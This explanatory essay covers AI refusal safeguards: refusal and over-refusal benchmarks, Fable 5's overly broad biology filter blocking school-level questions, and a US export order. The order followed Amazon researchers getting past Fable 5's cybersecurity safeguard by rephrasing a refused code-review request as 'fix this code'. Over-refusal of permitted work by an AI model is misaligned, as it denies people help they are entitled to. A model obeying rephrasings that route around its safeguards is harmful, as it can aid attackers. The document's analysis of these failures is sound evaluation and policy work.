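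Outside tests don't depend on the company's choice of examples. Anyone with an account can ask harmless questions and count the refusals. Testing for misses requires dangerous questions and people who can judge the answers, so fewer organisations can do it.

### An independent benchmark of both errors

SecureBio has built a benchmark for refusals called BioTIER. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 requests, all written by hand by 15 experts with doctorates or equivalent knowledge and approved by consensus over three rounds. They fall into three groups:

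- 249 requests for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse for everyone
- 149 requests about dual-use research, which a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers
- 144 harmless requests, some of them close to dangerous subjects, which a model should always answer.

SecureBio ran the benchmark on 52 models from 10 developers. Refusal rates for the first two groups of requests ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Over-refusal was much rarer. Most models answered nearly every harmless request, and the lowest rate was 75%. SecureBio shares the requests only with developers and verified biosecurity researchers.

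The most cautious models refused more harmless requests, but mostly those closest to dangerous subjects. SecureBio concludes that a clearer definition of what to refuse could reduce both errors. One change during the study suggests that reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other. Google added a layer of refusals to Gemini 3.1 Pro that raised its refusals of dangerous requests by almost 30% without affecting its answers to harmless ones.

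LatchBio, a biology software company, reached a similar conclusion about Grok 4.6. The model's safeguards effectively detected malicious biological work and caused no mistaken refusals on the company's other biology tests. LatchBio found that stricter safeguards in other models often blocked harmless tasks, such as designing cancer vaccines. These are one company's tests, but they add to the evidence that a developer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other.

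### From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra

The results for OpenAI's latest models show a tradeoff between the two errors. OpenAI's own test measures whether the model handles severe and dual-use biology requests safely and whether it answers benign ones. For BioTIER, SecureBio tested a version of each model with its safeguards on.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
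| OpenAI: dual-use requests handled safely | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| OpenAI: benign requests not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| BioTIER: correct refusals | | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| BioTIER: harmless requests allowed | | 99% | 95.3% |

On OpenAI's biology test, Astra's rate of unsafe responses to dual-use requests was 3.0%, down from Sol's 8.9%, but its refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls the increase in refusals a slight regression. It reports that Astra improved on both errors in OpenAI's general safety tests, so biology is an exception. Astra also does better than the older GPT-5.5 on all three measures. Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 but refused far fewer benign requests, and Astra lost a little of that improvement in refusals.

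OpenAI's figures cover only the model's own responses, not the monitors that block further requests. The results table has no sample sizes, so readers cannot tell whether a change of 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance. Refusing a legitimate virologist's dual-use question also counts as a safe response, so part of the rise to 0.970 may be over-restriction.

On BioTIER, Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of dangerous requests, about half of Sol's 33.8%. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. If SecureBio used all 542 requests, Astra wrongly answered about 67 fewer than Sol and wrongly refused about five more. A difference of five is small enough that chance may account for some of it.

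This exchange looks excellent only because BioTIER contains nearly three dangerous requests for every harmless one. If real traffic had 1,000 harmless requests near the boundary for every dangerous one, then for every 1,000 harmless requests Astra would wrongly refuse 37 more and stop 0.167 more dangerous ones. That is about 220 additional wrongful refusals for each additional dangerous request stopped, which may still be worthwhile in biology but would be hard to justify for less serious harm.

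Not all of Astra's remaining failures on BioTIER would usefully help an attacker. SecureBio counts a response as a refusal if a panel of models judges that it doesn't really answer the question, and the responses that do answer vary in how dangerous they are. But BioTIER doesn't yet test jailbreaks or non-English requests, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the best models correctly refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests, a higher rate than Astra's.

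### Fable 5's broad start in biology

Anthropic made a much larger correction to the biology safeguards on Fable 5. When it released the model on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. In the launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and promised to reduce false positives afterwards.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained the decision. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift that was not available elsewhere. A broad filter was quick to build and let people use the model for everything else, while waiting for a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic knew the broad filter would frustrate biologists, but it considered this acceptable because misuse could be catastrophic.

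The day after the release, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

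*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous study, tested the model on 120 multiple-choice exam questions from the public MMLU collection. The filter blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 in computer security. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

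The study concluded that the filter was harsher on school biology than on virology. With only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the filter treated both subjects alike. A rule aimed at dangerous research should block much less of a school course than of virology, and the safer conclusion is that this filter did not. The headline rate of 36% means little by itself, since a different mix of subjects could have produced anything from 0% to 100%.

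*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from professional evaluators. These varied just as widely:

| Who tested Fable 5 | What they asked | Share blocked or passed to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ability | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

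Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter blocked, and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly. For such questions, the fallback made wrongful blocks much less disruptive. Customers who used the model through their own software and hadn't set up a fallback got no answer to a blocked question.

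### What the August revision changed

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution it uses to train the classifier. It described harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then generated new training examples from the revised document, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Anthropic deployed the new version on its own products on 6 August.

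The revision stopped restricting everyday questions about health and biology, such as what a laboratory result means, what might cause a symptom or how a cell works. It also let healthcare professionals get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology, molecular design, professional biology research and drug development stayed restricted because Anthropic still considers them dual-use.

Anthropic reported that in its testing the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it described the 85% as a reduction in blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different measure. Suppose the old classifier blocked 900 elementary requests and 100 research requests, and the new one still blocked all the research requests. An 85% drop in elementary blocks would leave 235 blocks, so the total would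 fall by only 76.5%. For the total to fall by 85%, elementary blocks would have to fall by about 94%. Both descriptions can be right only if research requests were a very small share of the blocks. Under either one, ordinary users had far fewer interruptions.

Anthropic's evidence on misses is much weaker. In its August announcement, the company says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate to compare with the 85%. That wording could describe a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests or one that misses 5%. The announcement's diagram shows the boundary moving towards dual-use content, into what had been a safety margin. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes benign from dual-use requests. This would explain fewer wrongful blocks without more misses, but readers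 have to take it on trust.

Anthropic could have gathered better evidence without searching all of Fable 5's traffic, because narrowing a filter can create new misses only among requests that the old version blocked and the new one allows. It could have run both versions on the same traffic and asked experts to label a sample of the newly allowed requests. If a sample of 3,000 contained nothing harmful, the harmful share of those requests would probably be below one in 1,000. Publishing that figure would barely help attackers. The comparison wouldn't reveal attacks that both versions miss or how attackers would respond to the change, so the company would still need adversarial testing.

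Anthropic has published more about misses in cybersecurity. In addition to internal and automated testing, it commissioned two outside organisations to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and it reported no jailbreak of critical severity. This is useful evidence about the most severe failures, but it isn't a miss rate either.

By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the content is outside the classifier's intended scope, and dual-use research is inside it. Blocking a vaccine researcher's question about a virus is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition, even though the researcher's work is legitimate. The low rate is good news for students and patients, but it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks biologists doing legitimate dual-use research.

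The restriction on research has remained in place through two new versions of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5. However, life scientists can now apply to a verification programme for adjusted safeguards, so at least some of them have another way to get help.

Starting with a broad filter was defensible as a temporary measure because the uplift was potentially severe, most blocked users still got an answer, and Anthropic later narrowed the filter. It would have been easier to defend if Anthropic had tested the filter on a school biology course before the release. The test would have taken an afternoon, and a rule that permitted basic education could have prevented many of the complaints.

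### Finding the cause of an error

A company that receives a complaint first has to decide whether the rule or the classifier is at fault. It can find out by having two experts apply the written rule to the request without knowing what the classifier did. The experts need to see everything the classifier received, including files and search results. The table applies this check to cases under the earlier draft cybersecurity rule.

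| What happened | What the rule requires | Likely fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the repair of a known flaw | Allow | Classifier | Add similar repairs to the training examples |
| The filter blocks a hospital engineer's search of an abandoned program | Block | Rule, if the cost is no longer acceptable | Add an exception or speed up verification |
| An unverified user gets a working exploit | Block | Classifier | Retrain and test similar requests |
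| An attacker finds a flaw through a permitted source-code search | Allow | Possibly the rule | Compare the harm and benefit of all such searches |
| The experts disagree about whether reading memory counts as access | Unclear | Wording | Define the term and label the examples again |

Retraining the classifier can't fix a rule that is too broad, and redrafting the rule doesn't help when the classifier is misapplying it. Fable 5's early blocks on school biology came from the rule, since Anthropic had chosen to restrict nearly the whole subject, so the correction had to begin with the constitution.

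Companies should also report the effects of improving the classifier and changing the rule separately. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1. Part of that expected reduction came from a more precise classifier, and part came from a new rule that lets everyone search for vulnerabilities, which Opus 5 already allowed for source code. The 60% figure doesn't show how much better the classifier became at enforcing the same rule.

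### Deciding in advance when to change the rule

A company that waits for complaints will respond mainly to its loudest users. It can avoid this by writing down, before a rule takes effect, what evidence would make it loosen or tighten each clause. For a biology rule, the triggers might be:

- *Loosen* if the filter blocks more than 2% of a fixed type of harmless question, or if tests show that widely available models already give the same help.
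- *Tighten* if investigators confirm one case of serious help towards a weapon, if testers find a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request, or if a new model passes an indicative threshold.

The company should tighten the rule immediately after one serious miss, but loosen it only after measuring a pattern of wrongful blocks and testing the new version. A wrongful block usually delays the user by an hour or leaves them with a worse answer, and the company can make up for some of that later, but it can't take back instructions it has given to an attacker. Emergency restrictions should still expire unless the company renews them, because otherwise each incident would make the rule permanently stricter.

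Numerical triggers need large enough samples. Suppose the filter really blocks 1% of harmless questions, and staff test it every month with 200 of them. By chance, it would block more than 2% in about one month out of 20, so the trigger would have an almost even chance of firing falsely at least once in a year. With 2,000 questions a month, this would almost never happen.

### Testing the correction

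Before the new version takes effect, engineers should test it on every error the company has confirmed, both wrongful blocks and misses. Otherwise, a correction that unblocks school biology could also reopen a gap that an earlier correction closed. OpenAI tested Astra this way, using jailbreaks that had worked before, and found no material regressions.

Old cases become too easy, though. On one set of biology attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI points out that attacking programs had designed these prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates how weak Sol is in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data for Astra, which makes Astra's score more convincing. Engineers should likewise keep some confirmed errors out of the training data, because a perfect score on cases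 the classifier has already learned proves very little.

Testing also needs to include new attacks. OpenAI's automated search for them used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time in one part of the work alone, and found more jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. After OpenAI added protections against these, four private firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Such results are easier to interpret when the company also publishes how much effort the testers made, because finding nothing in a day is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in three months.

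Testing has to continue after the change. During the three months when SecureBio was completing BioTIER, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous requests, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A safety report published at launch can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model keeps the same name. Every published error rate should include the date and the filter version.

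Finally, each clause needs a review date, and a broad precaution needs an early one. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier 58 days after the model's release, so it could have promised a review within 60 days and kept the promise. Users would then have known how long to wait. The remaining restriction on professional research also needs a review date, by which time Anthropic should have evidence from its verification programme on what biologists ask for, how often the classifier blocks their requests and whether any member has misused the access.

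## When a government writes the rule

A company that writes its own rules can usually punish a user only by closing the account, whereas the law can punish both the user and the developer. The company can also correct a bad rule within weeks, while amending a law takes about as long as making it. Legislators have to publish a rule before anyone must obey it, and US agencies usually have to invite comments on a draft first. A company can restrict a model because it can't rule out a danger, but a government that wants to impose a penalty generally has to prove a violation, and the accused can appeal to a court.

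US export control law gives less protection than this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual duty to take public comments and from the ordinary process for challenging an agency in court. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. In June 2026, the US government used this law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

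Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners received it. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models.

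Accounts of the next 24 hours conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that officials saw the export of Fable as a security threat. Both reports mention a 90-minute deadline.

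The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the main provision, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

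The order left Americans free to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow way around the safeguards should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

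An earlier dispute may partly explain this. According to unnamed officials cited in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, the government had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One of those was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld the name of a partner, and said Anthropic had quickly revoked the Korean company's access. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency were pressing for export controls before Amazon's report arrived.

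One official also accused Anthropic of ignoring a voluntary testing scheme under a 2 June executive order. That order gave officials 60 days to work out which models needed extra scrutiny, so the process was not fully in place when Anthropic released Fable 5.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris gives the fullest public description in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the research paper privately. The researchers had asked several models to review code for security issues, using open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. After several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

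Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic did choose her as a reader, so her account is less independent than a government-commissioned review.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the method got past a safeguard, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If those results are right, the method gave an attacker almost no uplift.

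Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, repeats a more serious account from press reports, in which the bypass made it possible to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. The government has not published its evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned three days after the order that nearly all public information was second-hand, often from people with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's later retests are better evidence than the press reports because they name the models and tasks, so others can check them, but they come from the company under investigation.

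### The terms of return

On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The published terms are general. According to the letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and report malicious activity.

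Anthropic describes more specific commitments. It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company has trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. It says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

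The new classifier flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and after the return complained of "trigger-happy guardrails". When Anthropic opened vulnerability searches to all users of Fable 5.1 in September, it allowed the request that Fable 5 had refused in Amazon's test.

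### How well the order matched the evidence

The order was a poor fit for the reported bypass because it restricted access by nationality, while Amazon's finding concerned a task. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass but denied a British hospital a tool for repairing its software. The finding also gave no reason to restrict Mythos 5, because bypassing Fable's safeguards doesn't change what vetted partners can do with a model that has fewer safeguards.

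Suppose a model has 10,000 honest users, 60% of them foreign, and 1,000 attackers, 80% of them foreign. A nationality rule that bars foreign users leaves 4,000 honest users and 200 attackers. The ratio of honest users to attackers doubles, from 10:1 to 20:1, but most honest users lose access. In the earlier example of trusted access, identity and experience checks raised the ratio 18-fold and kept 90% of the honest testers.

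A restriction based on nationality fits the concern about Mythos somewhat better. If officials feared that a foreign state would get the model through a careless partner, they had a reason to control who received it. But requiring a licence for each foreign organisation, or for certain countries, would have addressed that fear. The letter cited an export regulation on military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mondaq calls it unprecedented to use that regulation for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person.

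The legal basis was new in other ways too. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its existing power was at least doubtful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that one customer sued, partly on this ground, but dropped the case once access returned. As a result, no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

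The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could know how far the bypass reached. Fable 5 contained one of the strongest hacking models in existence, it had been public for three days, and officials may have had intelligence they could not share. The case for precaution applies to governments as well as companies. It would justify a short pause while CAISI ran the same requests on older models, but not an order "until further notice" that stated no reason and no test for ending it. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and officials could have checked that claim quickly.

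### Wassenaar and "intrusion software"

Export controls had unintentionally affected security researchers before. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, they added tools for "intrusion software" to their shared control list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The definition of intrusion software covered software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. The software also had to extract or change data, or else modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it would run instructions from outside. The controls applied to products for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with such software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software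 itself.

That exclusion helped researchers less than its drafters expected. Many exploits, including those written by researchers, change a program's path so that it runs instructions supplied from outside. Because "technology" in export law includes technical information, a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign product could need a licence to send its maker a detailed explanation of how to exploit it. Moussouris, who later served on the US expert group that renegotiated the text, writes that the language inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

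The United States proposed its own version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and made refusal the default for items with zero-day capabilities. Google objected that it might need thousands of licences, and that a company should be able to discuss such software with its own engineers abroad. The Commerce Department received hundreds of comments, many of them critical, and decided to renegotiate the international text instead of finishing the rule.

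In December 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, and narrowed the control on software. The United States then wrote its rule around a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, in force since March 2022. The exception allows most exports without a licence, with limits for embargoed countries and for many government customers. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's authorisation.

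Like the best of the company rules, the final rule depends on the task, the recipient and the owner's permission, and it names the legitimate work that it exempts. But it arrived more than eight years after the original control. In the United States, public comment stopped a bad draft before it became law, but countries that had adopted the 2013 wording sooner had to work under it. The June 2026 order took about a day and had no comment period, so nobody outside the government could point out its problems in advance.

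### Rules for dual-use biological research

US policy on biological research combines two features that a rule can depend on, the subject and the task. The 2012 federal policy listed 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making an agent easier to spread or harder to treat. A federally funded project needed special review if it used a listed agent or toxin and could reasonably be expected to produce a listed effect.

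The list of agents is easy to apply because researchers know which agents they have, but the list of effects takes judgement because they can't fully predict what an experiment will do. Requiring a match on both lists keeps ordinary work on a dangerous agent, such as developing a test for it, out of the review. The weakness is that a list can't include a threat nobody has thought of. The 2012 list of agents contained no coronaviruses, for instance.

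A revised policy, published in May 2024, expanded both lists and added a second category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. That category depends more on what a pathogen can do than on whether it is listed, so it covers some pathogens the lists miss but leaves reviewers more room to disagree. AI developers face the same choice between naming pathogens and describing what they can do when they write biology rules for a model.

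The policy's status is unsettled. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for some of the research and told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The office missed that deadline. A developer or laboratory that wants to borrow the 2024 definitions should first check whether a replacement has appeared. The order also raised the penalties, so a violation can make a researcher ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. Neither the old nor the revised policy directly governs private work without federal money, although the order asked for a plan to cover it.

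### Laws that make developers keep their own promises

California, New York and the European Union require large developers to explain how they judge and reduce severe risks, and make it an offence not to. They mostly don't define which kinds of help AI models are forbidden to give.

| | California: Transparency in Frontier AI Act | New York: RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
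| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the full duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Close to California's test | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days by type |
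| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example, but excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. That exclusion builds a crude version of uplift into the definition.

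A developer may still change its thresholds, but it must publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons. It may also word its thresholds vaguely, which makes them easier to comply with. The Act forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This helps against a company that claims to have run a test it never ran, but much less against one that sets its threshold too high.

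The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the bill much closer to California's law. New York's version keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

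The EU goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to define risk tiers in measurable terms, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The risks they must always consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber offence. Officials can therefore read material that the public can't see and object to a weak threshold before it causes harm.

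The EU's fines are also large enough to matter. A developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A $1 million fine in California might cost the same company less than delaying a release by a few days, so the publicity and the risk of a court case probably deter it more than the money.

These laws regulate the process for deciding whether a model should write a proof of concept for a security tester, but none of them specifies the answer.

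### Computing power and revenue as proxies

Legislators have to say who must obey before anyone has tested the model. The amount of computation used in training serves as a proxy for capability because developers know it in advance and an inspector can check it. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers in a model, and each token of training text:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with a trillion parameters (N) on 17 trillion tokens (D) takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold. Training one with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's.

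Training computation becomes a worse proxy for ability as methods improve. Suppose each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, below California's threshold, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in four, below both thresholds. Training computation also leaves out what happens after training, such as the work of the helper agents that GPT-6 Astra could use in OpenAI's tests.

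Specialised models are a larger gap, because a model trained on biological sequences can be small and still help with dangerous design work. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold for such models at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws have no equivalent.

A revenue threshold has a different purpose, which is to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Large companies can better afford lawyers and safety staff. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A start-up with billions from investors may have almost no sales, and a developer that gives its model away may earn little from a system that anyone can run without a filter. California partly addresses this by giving smaller frontier developers lighter duties.

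The EU handles errors in its proxy best. The Commission can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, and a provider above the line can argue that its model poses no such risk. Computation determines which models officials examine first, but evidence about capability can change the result. Amazon's finding shows why that evidence matters. If Anthropic's retests are right, its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, so neither model size nor the developer's revenue would have predicted the help it gave.

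### An unfinished federal guide

The US government has a draft method for judging such evidence, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and manage it before release. After release, developers should watch for misuse, respond to it, and publish suitable information. The second draft added advice on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and put more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do.

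NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes its practices as voluntary. The comment period closed in March 2025, but NIST has apparently never finalised the guide, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still lists it as in consultation. A final version would not have bound Lutnick, but it would have given his department an agreed way to assess Amazon's finding, by asking what an attacker could do with Fable 5 that they couldn't do with the other models available that week.

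### Detailed public rules or supervised company rules

The best argument for detailed public rules is that they apply equally to everyone and people can know them in advance. Companies set their own risk thresholds under pressure from competitors, and they decide which security firms get access to the best tools. A legislature has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should accept. Public rules would also give users somewhere to appeal. The June order lacked most of these advantages because it was a private letter to one company about a weakness that probably existed elsewhere. Its shortcomings are a reason to oppose that kind of government action more than to oppose public rules.

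Supervised company rules can be changed faster and written in more detail than government rules. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in 58 days, while the Wassenaar correction took years. The line between harmless and dangerous help depends on what other models can do, which changes every few months, so a statute that listed forbidden exploit techniques would soon be both too broad and too narrow. Some of the detail also has to stay secret. Developers see the traffic, run the classifiers and employ most of the specialists.

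But supervision can fail too. A regulator that relies on a company for its evidence may come to see the risks as the company does, and private negotiations favour firms with good access to officials. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary on the episode, raises the concern that only a few companies' models will get through, and calls for at least a predictable process.

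A sensible division is to put the parts that change slowly into law. These include the harms to prevent, the duty to test and to publish thresholds, incident reporting, protection for staff who raise concerns, and a right of appeal for users and applicants. Companies can write the detailed boundary between allowed and forbidden help, provided a public body with its own experts can read the unpublished rules, repeat the tests and order changes. This resembles the EU's approach, which depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff.

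Governments also need an emergency power, because a dangerous model can spread faster than any legislature can act. An order under that power should state the finding, the task it restricts and the evidence that would end it, and a judge should be able to review any secret parts. It should expire after perhaps two weeks unless officials renew it with new evidence. Mondaq suggests that the Commerce Department could also publish the technical parameters of concern as a temporary control on every developer, which existing export law already allows. Other companies would then know which findings might force them to withdraw a model, which they can't learn from the terms of Fable 5's return.
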